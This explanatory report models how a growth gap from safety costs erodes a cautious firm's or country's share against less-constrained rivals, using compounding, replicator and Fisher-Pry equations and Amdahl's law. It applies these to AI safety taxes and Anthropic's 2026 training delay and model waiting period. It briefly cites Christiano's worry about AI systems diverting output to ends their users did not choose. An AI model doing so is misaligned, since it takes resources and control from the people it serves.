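# How fast less-constrained actors outgrow cautious ones: growth-rate models and evidence

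## The question and the terms it needs

Companies and countries that limit their use of artificial intelligence (AI) for safety may grow more slowly than rivals that don't. Economists, AI-governance researchers and a few philosophers have built models to estimate how large a growth gap a careful company or country can tolerate, and for how long.

Suppose two firms sell the same AI service, which pays invoices for other companies. The software reads each invoice, compares it with the order, sends the money, and sometimes changes a supplier's bank details. At the first firm, a person approves every consequential action, such as any payment above $10,000 or any change of bank details, while at the second the software acts alone. The first firm has to pay reviewers, and its clients sometimes wait overnight. The second can charge less and finish sooner, but it can also send a large sum to a fraudster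 without anyone checking the payment first.

The first firm is a *cautious actor*, meaning a firm, developer or country that accepts a cost, delay or limit on its use of AI in order to reduce harm. The second is a *less-constrained actor*, a rival that does not accept it. Neither label implies that an actor is right or wrong. The first firm's reviewers may catch almost nothing. The second firm may have better software and little need for reviewers, or clients may gladly pay extra for a human check.

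How large must the second firm's advantage be, and how long must it last, before the first loses customers, investment or influence that it cannot regain? Duration matters because a large advantage that lasts three months can do less damage than a small one that lasts twenty years. The possibility of recovery matters too. The first firm might lose a tenth of its clients and win them back a couple of years later, after a scandal at its rival. But if its investors have left, its engineers have changed employer and its clients have rebuilt their accounts departments around the rival's software, it may not recover even when its costs fall to the rival's level.

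### Growth, compounding and share

A growth rate is the change in something's size over a period, usually a year, as a fraction of its size at the start. Suppose two firms each begin with yearly revenue of $100 million, and the cautious one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 15%. (Real firms grow less steadily.) After one year they have $110 million and $115 million. In the second year the cautious firm's 10% applies to $110 million, so it adds $11 million instead of $10 million. This effect, in which each year's growth increases the base for the next, is called compounding. After ten years the cautious firm has about $259 million and the other about $405 million. Without compounding they would have $200 million and $250 million.

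Doubling time is how long something takes to double at a constant growth rate. It is 7.3 years at 10% annual growth and 5.0 years at 15%. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives a fair approximation.

Percentage growth rates are awkward over periods longer than a year or two because they do not add up. Ten years of 10% growth produce total growth of 159%, not 100%. Modellers therefore often measure growth in log points, the natural logarithm of the ratio of an actor's size at the end of the year to its size at the start. Growth of 10% is 0.095 log points, and growth of 15% is 0.140. Log points add up across years, and dividing 0.693 by the yearly figure gives the exact doubling time in years. The *growth gap* is the less-constrained actor's growth rate minus the cautious actor's, in log points a year. It is about 0.044 for the two invoice firms.

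Market share is one firm's sales divided by all the sales in its market. If the two firms have the market to themselves, each starts with 50%, and after ten years the cautious one has 39%. Yet its revenue has more than doubled in that time. It has hired people every year and has never had to turn to its creditors. A shrinking firm is in a different position, with fewer clients each year, staff to dismiss and debts that it may not be able to pay. Growing more slowly than others costs a firm its relative weight: investors compare it with its rival, suppliers give the bigger buyer better terms, and it has less say in what the trade regards as normal practice. (The two can also come apart the other way. In a declining market a firm that shrinks slowly gains share.)

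Whether slower growth is a loss depends on the firm's goals. A firm that only wants to serve its clients and pay its staff can tolerate a falling market share for a long time. The decline matters more to a firm that is cautious partly to make the whole industry cautious, because its example has less influence as its share falls.

### The safety tax

The *safety tax*, or *alignment tax*, is what a cautious firm gives up, in money, time or performance, by building a safer system instead of an equally capable one made without such care. Alignment is the work of making an AI system try to do what people want it to do. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who described it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher.

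The tax includes developers' time, extra computing power and weaker performance as well as money, according to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*. The same entry says that nobody has a reason to use the unaligned system if the tax is zero, while at the maximum tax the aligned system is useless and the only choice is between unaligned AI and no AI. Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* applies the tax only to the work of giving a system the right aims. From here on, this report uses the term more broadly, to include approvals by the reviewer at the invoice firm, who is not part of the AI system.

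Christiano set out the underlying worry earlier, in Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*. He measured a system's efficiency by comparing its cost with that of the cheapest system able to do the same task, and its safety by the fraction of its output that the user actually captures, with the rest going to ends the user did not choose. He argued that if unsafe systems are far more efficient, resources invested in them compound faster than resources invested safely, and humanity's share of influence shrinks. He guessed that society could probably handle an efficiency gap of 10% but probably not a tenfold one.

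His second measure makes the comparison between two competing firms more complicated. If a system produces 20% more than a safe rival but diverts 30% of its output, its owner receives 84% of what the safe system would have delivered. The resources under the system's control may still grow quickly, but they no longer all belong to the owner.

A more formal version comes from Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, who model developers that divide their computing power between safety and performance. A developer's level of safety is

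s = A · X^α · p^(−θ)

where X is the computing power that it spends on safety, p is the performance of its system, and A and α fix how much safety a given amount of computing buys. The tax is in θ. If θ is 1, doubling the system's performance halves the safety that the same spending delivers, and the developer must spend more to stay where it was. If θ is zero, better performance does not make safety any dearer. Even then safety is not free, because computing power that goes to safety cannot go to performance.

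Some measures mainly cause delay. In 2017, Yudkowsky proposed a figure for this on a page now at the Alignment Forum under the title *Aligning adds time*. He estimated that a hurried but careful project would need at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less, than one that cuts every corner, given the same ideas and similar computing resources. A two-year project would take at least three years, and a ten-year project at least twelve. His support was mostly analogy: NASA has written nearly bug-free code at a hundred times the usual cost per line, and most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. These comparisons make a substantial delay plausible, but they don't measure one for AI. He also noted that when major actions must go through a person, as at the invoice firm, that person limits the speed of the whole process, however fast the software becomes.

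That cost may well rise. Christiano noted on Arbital that the penalty for human involvement grows as AI gets cheaper relative to human labour, and Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, expected keeping a person in the loop to become very expensive. The invoice firm's reviewers might add 5% to its costs today and 50% once the software is nearly free, even if their wages stay the same.

But a careful firm need not check everything. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates that if one action in a thousand gets treatment that costs a hundred times as much, the total cost rises by only about 10%. The invoice firm already does something similar when it lets small payments through. The calculation works for money and computing power but less well for time, because a single approval can hold up all the steps that depend on it. It also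 assumes that the firm can tell in advance which actions are dangerous.

The size of the tax also changes as a technology matures. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, treats the tax as the ratio of required safety spending to capability spending, which varies with how capable the technology is. Some problems have solutions that cost little to reapply, such as fire-resistant materials for buildings. Others keep coming back, and he gives computer security as an example. He expects the tax on a typical technology to peak while people are still working out how to make it safe, then fall to a lower, lasting level. He tentatively ranks the height of the peak as the most important factor in whether the world can coordinate to pay the tax, and the lasting level as the least important. For a firm worried about its rival's growth, the order could easily be reversed, since a lasting cost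 has more years to compound.

The tax can even be negative. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are safe as well as capable, so a maker that skimps on safety has a worse product to sell. *The case for a negative alignment tax* extends the argument to advanced AI in general. It also reports a survey of more than a hundred alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. The survey measures only opinions, and the opinion is a fairly weak claim, since two goals can be compatible even if work on one holds back the other somewhat. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the cautious firm starts at a disadvantage.

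### Who can lose, and what

The invoice firms are businesses that use AI. Developers of frontier models (the most capable AI systems of their time), countries, and blocs of countries face the same question under different conditions. They may stand to lose market share, a technical lead, or political influence (the power to set rules that others follow). Any of these actors may have more than one of these at stake, and can have one without another. A developer can keep the best model and lose most of its customers to a cheaper one, and a country with a modest share of world output can still write rules that foreign companies obey.

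The models give different results for each kind of actor. A business usually has many competitors, often buys its AI from the same suppliers as they do, and can go bankrupt. The relevant claim for businesses is the old one that markets weed out inefficient firms, and the relevant period is how long clients take to switch. A country does not go out of business when its growth falls behind. It can tax, subsidise and ban activities within its borders, and its relative decline may take decades, although a military rival can make a much shorter lag dangerous. Over the longest periods the question becomes more philosophical, and some writers fear that good values may be uncompetitive.

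*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. When leads are this short, a delay that an invoice firm would hardly notice can put a developer behind its competitors.

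If an actor can survive a small handicap, it can be cautious on its own. Otherwise, caution requires an agreement among rivals or a law that binds them all.

Anthropic has acted on both views in the same year. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to stop training if its models' abilities ran too far ahead of its safety work. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said such unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". According to the new policy document, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, if one developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Yet in November the company unilaterally delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The two decisions are compatible if a lone developer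 can pause for six weeks without falling too far behind but cannot stop indefinitely. The growth models are meant to estimate where the limit lies between the two.

Amodei's own programme has the same division. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but left common limits on the pace of progress to coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then among governments, including authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Anthropic is still among the leading developers, so it survived those sacrifices, but Amodei is describing his own company and does not quantify the sacrifices in that essay.

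For countries, the disagreement is over how much caution is enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks of advanced AI very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States probably cannot reduce the risks that far without an international agreement.

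## How a difference in growth rates changes market share

The simplest growth model needs only the starting sizes of two rivals and the rate at which each one grows. Let C be the size of the cautious actor and L the size of the less-constrained one. Size can mean revenue, computing power, national output or anything else that compounds. If the cautious actor grows by g log points a year and the growth gap is d, then after t years

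C(t) = C₀ · e^(g·t)

L(t) = L₀ · e^((g + d)·t)

where C₀ and L₀ are the starting sizes and e is about 2.718. Dividing the first line by the second gets rid of g:

C(t) / L(t) = (C₀ / L₀) · e^(−d·t)

The cautious firm therefore loses the same share in a boom as in a slump if its rival outgrows it by the same number of log points in both.

The ratio C/L is the cautious actor's *share odds*, its share divided by the share of everyone else. A firm with half the market has odds of 1, and a firm with a fifth of it has odds of 0.25. Taking logarithms gives

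ln(odds after t years) = ln(odds at the start) − d·t

This is a straight line that falls by d each year. For the two invoice firms, it falls from zero to −0.44 in ten years, which gives odds of 0.64 and the same 39% share as the year-by-year compounding. If nothing changes, the cautious firm's share falls to 29% after twenty years and 21% after thirty.

The share itself follows a curve, because it can't go above 100% or below zero. In a year the cautious firm loses roughly d · s · (1 − s), where s is its share. The invoice firm loses 1.1 percentage points a year at a 50% share, but would lose only 0.2 points at 95% or 5%. The rival's share therefore follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end. A cautious actor that dominates its market can thus lose share for years at a rate that looks harmless, even though the logarithm of its odds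 falls at the same rate throughout.

A firm's total loss in log odds is the gap in growth rates multiplied by how long the gap lasts. A gap of 0.4 per year that lasts three months lowers the log odds by 0.1, which takes a firm's market share from 50% to 47.5%. If the gap is only 0.02 per year but lasts twenty years, the log odds fall by 0.4 and the share drops from 50% to 40%.

### The same equation in biology and technology

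Written as a rate of change, the model is

ds/dt = −d · s · (1 − s)

Biologists know this as the two-type case of the *replicator equation*. Its general form is

ds_i/dt = s_i · (f_i − f̄)

where s_i is the share of type i in a population, f_i is its fitness (here, its growth rate) and f̄ is the average fitness of the whole population, weighted by share. A type gains share if it grows faster than the average. According to Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, Taylor and Jonker introduced the equation to describe how natural selection changes the mix of behaviours in a population, and Schuster and Sigmund later named it. Ecologists and geneticists had used close relatives of it long before. The geneticist R. A. Fisher had proposed the same rule for the case where fitness is constant, as *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"* points out.

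The derivation does not require living things. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) derives the replicator equation in one step from two pools of capital that grow at different rates, without assuming that any trader makes the best possible choice.

Engineers call the two-actor version the *Fisher-Pry equation*, after a 1971 model of how new technologies replace old ones. (This Fisher is not the geneticist.) *Macrodynamics of Technological Change* (Peterka 1977) describes how Fisher and Pry plotted the new technology's share odds against time on a logarithmic scale for 17 substitutions. The points lay close to straight lines. Fisher and Pry also measured each substitution's takeover time, the number of years the new technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of the market. The takeover time was 58 years for synthetic rubber, 42 for open-hearth steel replacing Bessemer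 steel, and 10.5 for the basic oxygen furnace replacing the open hearth. Since the takeover time is 4.4 divided by the growth gap, these figures imply gaps of about 0.08, 0.10 and 0.42 a year.

The fit is impressive, but not every substitution stayed on its line. Synthetic rubber departed from its line during the Second World War, when a large wartime effort sped up the substitution. The list also put the halfway point for plastic replacing metal in cars at 1981, but cars are still mostly metal. A straight line through the early years of a substitution shows the past gap in growth rates, and that gap can close before the new technology becomes dominant.

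Kaldasch (2013), in *Evolutionary Model of a Anonymous Consumer Durable Market*, connects the two traditions. In his model, manufacturers of goods such as televisions or refrigerators use their sales revenue to make more of whatever sells. From this he derives the replicator equation for sales, which becomes the Fisher-Pry equation when there are two products and one has a constant advantage.

### How long a given loss takes

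Rearranging the straight line gives the time t that an actor takes to fall from share s₀ to share s₁:

t = [ln(s₀ / (1 − s₀)) − ln(s₁ / (1 − s₁))] / d

For a fall in market share from 50% to 10%, the numerator is 2.2, so the time is 2.2 divided by the gap in growth rates. The table gives the number of years for this and some other falls.

| Fall in share | Gap of 0.01 | Gap of 0.05 | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 1.0 |
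|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 40% | 41 | 8 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 50% to 25% | 110 | 22 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| 50% to 10% | 220 | 44 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 30% to 15% | 89 | 18 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| 10% to 1% | 240 | 48 | 12 | 2.4 |

A gap of 0.01 is roughly the difference between national economies growing at 2% and 3% a year. At a gap of 1.0, the ratio of the rival's size to the cautious actor's grows 2.7-fold every year, which can happen among young companies but not for long among countries. Most firms don't last as long as the times in the first column, while the times in the last column are shorter than many office leases.

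A share takes slightly longer to fall from 10% to 1% (last row) than from 50% to 10%, so an actor that has already lost most of its share may keep a small one for a long time.

Often the useful question runs the other way: how large must the gap be to do a certain amount of damage by a certain date? Swapping t and d in the formula gives

d = [ln(s₀ / (1 − s₀)) − ln(s₁ / (1 − s₁))] / t

A firm that falls from 30% to 15% of its market in five years has grown more slowly than the rest of the market by 0.887 / 5, or about 0.18 a year. If it grew by 10% a year, the rest of the market must have grown by about 31%. Managers can use the same calculation to check their beliefs about what is slowing the firm. If they believe that human review slows its growth by 0.05 a year and that it would otherwise keep pace, they should expect its share to fall from 30% to 25% after five years. A fall to 15% would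 mean that something else was also wrong, or that review slowed growth much more than they thought.

### More than two rivals

With many competitors, the change in an actor's share odds depends on the gap between its growth rate and the average growth rate of the others, weighted by their shares. A tiny rival that doubles every year hardly affects that average at first.

But the competitors' average growth rate can change even if no firm's growth rate does. Suppose the cautious firm has 30% of the market and grows by 0.10 log points a year. A second firm has 60% and grows at the same rate, and a newcomer has 10% and grows by 0.30. The weighted average for the other two firms is 0.129, a gap of only 0.029, so the cautious firm loses less than one percentage point of share in the first year. After ten years, the newcomer is the largest of the three, which raises the average to 0.21 and the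 gap to 0.11. The cautious firm's share has fallen to 18%. If its managers had assumed the gap would stay at its first-year level, they would have expected a share of 24%.

When a market has more than two competitors, the ratio between any two of them can still follow a straight line. Peterka plotted the ratios of wood, coal, oil and natural gas in world energy use over 110 years and found that each pair roughly did so. The line for oil against gas was flat, which made the two equal competitors. A firm in a crowded market therefore does better to compare its share with each rival's separately, because it can then spot a small, fast-growing rival years before that rival affects its overall share.

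### From efficiency to growth

The equations so far start from growth rates. A safety measure usually shows up first as higher costs or slower service, and its effect on growth depends on how quickly customers and capital respond. Evolutionary economists put a coefficient between the two. Fontanelli (2023), in *Theories of market selection*, gives the usual form:

next year's share = this year's share · [1 + χ · (E − Ē) / Ē]

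Here E is the firm's efficiency, or some other measure of how good its offer is, and Ē is the market average weighted by share. The coefficient χ (chi) is the *selection intensity*, which sets how strongly a difference in efficiency or quality affects the difference in growth. Fontanelli says it may stand for several things, including the costs of searching for and switching suppliers, and customers' poor knowledge of what is on offer.

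Suppose the cautious invoice firm is 10% less efficient than its rival and each has half the market. If χ is 1, the growth gap is a little over 0.10 and the cautious firm falls to a tenth of the market in about 21 years. If χ is 0.1, the same inefficiency takes more than two centuries to do the same damage, and if χ is zero it does none. The size of the handicap is therefore only half of what a forecaster needs. (Tests on firm-level data have mostly found weak selection.)

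Peterka gives one mechanism behind such a coefficient. In his model, producers pay for expansion out of their own profits. A producer grows at the rate (p − c) / k, where p is its price, c is its unit cost, and k is the capital it needs for each extra unit of yearly capacity. If two producers have the same p and k, the gap between their growth rates is the difference in their unit costs divided by k. For example, if reviewers add 10 cents to the cost of each invoice, and the capacity to handle one more invoice a year costs $2, the gap is 0.05.

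Peterka's formula reduces a producer's cost by the extra amount buyers will pay for better quality. If clients pay 10 cents more for a human check, the gap in the example disappears. The formula also assumes that firms have no lasting outside support. This assumption suits mature industries better than AI, where investors often pay for growth long before there are profits to reinvest.

### A gap in capability is not yet a gap in growth

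Having a worse product doesn't necessarily mean growing more slowly year after year. Economists often describe customers' choices with a *logit* model, in which every customer knows all the products and picks the one that he or she likes best, but tastes differ. With two products, the cautious firm's share is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(q/σ))

where q is how much better the average customer finds the rival's product, and σ (sigma) measures how much tastes vary. The logarithm of the share odds is simply −q/σ. Time does not appear in it.

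In the logit model, if clients rate the less-constrained invoice firm's service 0.44σ higher, the cautious firm gets 39% of the market. This is the same share it has after ten years in the growth model, but in the logit model its share is still 39% after twenty or thirty years.

*Fashion, fads and the popularity of choices* (Mercure, 2016) compares a logit model with an alternative, a form of the replicator equation. Mercure simulates four competing products and changes their attractiveness once, partway through. In the logit model, market shares jump to new values and stay there. In the alternative, they keep changing because consumers choose only among products they have seen others use, so popularity brings further sales. A constant tax therefore shifts shares once in the logit model but sets off a continuing substitution between products in the alternative. Mercure draws this conclusion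 about taxes, and it applies equally well to a safety tax.

Sandholm makes a similar distinction for behaviour in general. If people copy others who are doing better, the result is the replicator equation, and an option that nobody uses never comes back, whereas an abandoned option can return if people judge all the options afresh each time. This distinction affects whether a firm can recover lost market share. If the cautious firm has fallen to 5% and then finds a way to review payments at no cost, its share returns to 50% in the logit model with two otherwise equal firms. In the growth model, the gap in growth rates falls to zero, so its share stays at 5%.

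Because clients under contract cannot switch at once, a firm on its way to a stable 39% share loses share every year at first, just as it would with a true growth gap. The two cases can be distinguished by plotting the logarithm of the odds over time, which flattens out if the firm is approaching a new level and keeps falling in a straight line if there is a true growth gap.

Some evidence on AI itself comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between companies' models. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) finds that new models there gain users rapidly and then level off within weeks, as they would if a model's quality determined its share. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service, reports that open-source models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same intelligence.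 Yet open-source models stayed at 22–25% of use on OpenRouter for about a year, apart from a brief rise to 35%, according to the investor Tunguz (2025). One reason the lower price did not keep increasing their share may be that customers want different things, since Demirer and colleagues find that no single model leads in every use.

The plateau didn't last, however. In a later post Tunguz puts open models at 69% of the traffic that he could classify. That figure counts text processed, not money. If open models still charged a tenth as much, 69% of the text would bring in about 18% of the revenue. He also notes that demand for open models jumps when new ones appear, which fits a change in relative quality better than a steady growth gap. (Open and closed don't correspond to less constrained and cautious. The comparison shows only how shares respond to a large difference in price.)

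*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) fits a version of the logit model to six months of these data. Lisk had to group models because the price of any single model hardly changed, which makes it difficult to tell how customers would respond to a price change. Such estimates are still a weak basis for predicting how much market share a developer would lose from a given safety tax.

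A capability gap can turn into a growth gap in two ways. The stronger firm's extra sales may bring more sales, through reinvested profit or word of mouth. Or the difference in quality may widen. If q grows by 0.1σ every year, the logit model gives the same straight line as a growth gap of 0.1. If a developer always releases its models six months after its rival, the quality difference stays fixed as long as the pace of progress does.

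### What the basic model leaves out

The straight line depends on a constant gap. Short-term ups and downs matter little, because Peterka shows that the gap's average over the period is enough for a good approximation. A gap that depends on the shares themselves changes the result much more. In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets*, one type of trader loses its advantage as it becomes more common, so its share can settle at a middle level where both types do equally well. Something similar could happen to the invoice firms if unreviewed payments became common enough to be worth looking for and fraudsters began to target them.

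A firm's size can also help or hurt its growth, even when no firm has a better product. *Simple model of market share dynamics based on clients' firm-switching decisions* (Hickey, 2023) simulates this with clients who only occasionally reconsider their supplier. One firm ends up dominating when large firms attract clients more than in proportion to their size, and many small firms coexist when large firms attract them much less than in proportion. If leads widen with size, or economies grow faster as they get bigger, the times in the table are too long.

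The basic model leaves out copying. A cautious firm could narrow the gap by learning from its rival, hiring the rival's engineers or buying the same software once it becomes cheap.

The example also assumes that neither firm fails. The less-constrained firm sends payments without review for thirty years and never suffers a fraud large enough to close it, and the cautious firm never runs out of money. Neither firm changes its policy. The cautious firm keeps paying reviewers as its market share falls to 39%, then 21%, then 5%, and its rival never hires any.

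## How a safety measure turns into slower growth

Safety measures require cautious actors to pay reviewers, use computing power, wait for weeks and turn away requests. To predict how a measure affects market share, a modeller has to estimate how much these burdens slow growth, which depends mostly on whether they are one-time or ongoing.

A *level cost* makes an actor smaller once and leaves its later growth rate unchanged. A *growth cost* lowers its growth rate for as long as the safety measure is in place. Suppose the cautious invoice firm spends a tenth of its capital on a security system and then grows as fast as its rival again. Its share falls from 50% to 47% and stays there. If the firm instead adopts a measure that slows its growth by 0.02 log points a year, it loses half a percentage point of share in the first year. After a little over five years, it has lost as much share as it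 would have with the security system, and after thirty years its share is 35%. On a plot of the firm's log odds over time, the security system shows up as a single step down, while the slower growth shows up as a steady downward slope.

### A one-off delay

Suppose the market for an AI service doubles every nine months, and one firm stops growing for six weeks while it improves its security. The market grows by 0.693 / 0.75, or 0.92 log points a year, and six weeks is 0.115 of a year. The firm misses 0.107 log points of growth, which leaves it about 10% smaller than it would have been. If it then grows at the market's rate, the gap stays at about 10%. Against one rival of equal size that doesn't pause, its share falls from 50% to 47.3%.

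A delay makes a firm smaller than it would otherwise have been, by roughly the market's growth rate multiplied by the length of the delay. In a market that grows by 5% a year, the same six-week delay would make the firm only 0.6% smaller. The gap can widen later if the whole market speeds up. If the market came to double every three months, a firm that was still six weeks behind would be 27% smaller than it would have been without the delay.

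The calculation assumes that the firm stops growing, which usually overstates the loss because a developer that delays a new model can still sell its old ones. It may understate the loss if clients sign long contracts with the rival during those six weeks.

Repeated delays lower a firm's growth rate. A firm that loses six weeks every year in the fast market grows 0.107 log points a year more slowly than its rival, and its share falls from 50% to 10% in about 21 years.

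### A tax on reinvested output

Other measures take a regular slice of what an actor produces. If an actor reinvests part of its output, its growth rate is

g = i · a · (1 − τ) − δ

where i is the fraction of output that it reinvests, a is its yearly output per unit of capital, τ (tau) is the fraction of output that safety takes, and δ (delta) is the fraction of its capital that wears out each year. With half of output reinvested, output at 0.4 of capital and 5% depreciation, an actor that spends nothing on safety grows by 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 15% a year. A 10% safety tax cuts output to 0.36 of capital and growth to 13%.

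The growth gap is i · a · τ, or 0.02 a year. At that rate, a cautious actor that starts with half the market falls to a 45% share in ten years and 10% in 110. Depreciation doesn't change the gap, but it affects how serious the tax looks to the firm. If 15% of the capital wore out each year, the same tax would cut growth from 5% to 3%.

The tax slows growth only because the actor takes half of it out of reinvestment. If the actor kept reinvesting 0.20 of its capital each year and cut payments to its owners from 0.20 to 0.16, growth would stay at 15% and the owners would lose a fifth of their income. A firm with patient owners, or investors who will cover the difference, can pay a safety tax for years without growing more slowly.

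Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, makes a similar distinction for an AI lab that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on new capabilities. Giving safety research more computing power delays new capabilities if the power comes from capability research, but not if it comes from customers. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, Gan calculates that taking computing power only from customers could cut it to 51%. Taking it from capability research as well would lower the risk by at most one more percentage point. But Gan treats the lab's supply of computing power as already committed. If a developer buys next year's chips with this year's sales, losing customers would slow its growth too.

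The growth formula also assumes that each new unit of capital adds as much output as the one before. In the economist Robert Solow's 1956 model, each new unit adds less, so a constant tax leaves the economy smaller than it would have been but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. If 1% more capital raises output by a third of a percent, a common assumption for whole economies, a 10% tax eventually makes the economy about 15% smaller. AI that could replace workers would probably bring an economy closer to the growth formula's assumption, because firms could then expand their workforce by buying chips.

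### Human approval as a bottleneck

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the remaining parts come to take most of the time. The rule now known as Amdahl's law is

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p / k]

where p is the fraction of the original time that goes to work a machine can speed up, and k is how many times faster that work becomes.

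Suppose the invoice firms also install accounting systems for new clients. An installation takes the cautious firm 100 hours, five of which go to human approvals that hold up all other work. The rival skips the approvals and needs 95 hours. The table shows what happens as AI speeds up the rest of the work at both firms.

| Speed-up of the other work | Hours with approval | Hours without | Approval's share of the time |
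|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 95 | 5% |
| 10 times | 14.5 | 9.5 | 34% |
| 100 times | 5.95 | 0.95 | 84% |
| 1,000 times | 5.1 | 0.1 | 98% |

The approvals always take five hours. At first they make the cautious firm 5% slower than its rival, but once software speeds up both firms' other work a hundredfold, the cautious firm takes six times as long as its rival. However fast the software becomes, the cautious firm can never finish more than 20 times faster than it did at the start.

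Amdahl's law also implies that if the other work speeds up at a steady rate, the gap between the two firms' speeds widens each year by that rate multiplied by approval's share of the time. With software that doubles in speed every year, a rate of 0.69 log points, the gap widens by 0.03 log points a year at the start, 0.24 after a tenfold speed-up and 0.58 after a hundredfold one. A fixed approval step therefore slows growth only slightly at first, but seriously once the other work has become much faster.

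This applies to work in which each step cannot start until the previous one is finished. Ten reviewers can approve ten invoices at once. A firm that processes many small jobs can therefore keep up its total output by hiring, and its cost is mainly wages. Research is harder to divide this way because the result of one experiment often determines the next.

The limit is less strict if a developer can partly replace one input with another. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Labour includes people and AI systems, and compute is the processing power for experiments. With compute held constant, progress would fall by 32% if oversight halved effective labour, and would rise only 3.5-fold if AI increased labour tenfold.

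### A tax that changes as the technology matures

The examples so far keep the tax constant. In Cotton-Barratt's safety tax functions, the tax rises to a peak as the technology becomes more capable, then settles at a lower long-run level. Error-correcting codes, which protect messages from noise, have reached that lower level. They solve the problem but permanently take up a little capacity. The tax can also have several peaks, or none if the safety research is finished before the technology becomes efficient. For AI, he thinks the peak will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

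We can use the reinvestment formula to compare how much the peak and the long-run level of a safety tax reduce a firm's share. Suppose safety takes half of output for two years at the peak. With the same figures for reinvestment and output, the log odds of the firm's share fall by 0.2. A long-run tax of 2% would take fifty years to lower them as much. A developer that expects the decisive period of AI development to last a few years should therefore worry about the peak, while a country planning for a century has more reason to worry about the long-run level.

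No one knows how high the safety tax for AI will peak. Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each level of acceptable risk, and for AI these curves may be far apart because researchers don't know how hard it is to make AI safe. Two careful developers could then face very different safety taxes only because they disagree about what counts as safe enough.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

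In late 2026 Anthropic adopted several measures that affect growth in different ways. One was a six-week delay to its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. This moved the start from November to January at the earliest. In the announcement, which StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market flotation on record, so it depended less than most firms on current sales to pay for its growth.

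*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards could keep up. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Nolan adds that Anthropic could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

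Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on better models. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the wait prevents a new model from immediately starting to improve its successor and gives human researchers more time to study the model. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

If Anthropic keeps to its plan, the six-week delay will set its progress back once without lowering its later growth rate. The staff transfers slow growth for as long as they last. By Tadepalli's formula, a developer that moved a tenth of its research labour to safety would make software progress about 6% more slowly. The 14-day wait recurs with every frontier model, so the delays can add up.

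The AI Futures Project has estimated how much these waits would slow AI development, using a model in which AI takes over more and more of AI research. The forecasters run the model many times with and without a given policy, varying the uncertain inputs, and report the median change in the date of each milestone. Lifland gives estimates for AI that fully automates AI research and for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

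| Wait before research use | AI research automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days later |
| 60–90 days | 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | – |

In his figures for the longer wait, Lifland assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls a generous assumption.

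The total delay can be longer than a single wait because each model helps to build the next, but it is shorter than the sum of the waits. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that 14-day waits over six model generations would add at most 84 days of delay, assuming all progress stops during each wait. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half of that because research meanwhile continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

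Häggström, like Gould and Bostock, criticizes the delay for being small. Gould and Bostock note that it is far less than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The same estimate is reassuring for a developer worried about its rivals, because a measure that barely slows its progress reduces its lead only slightly.

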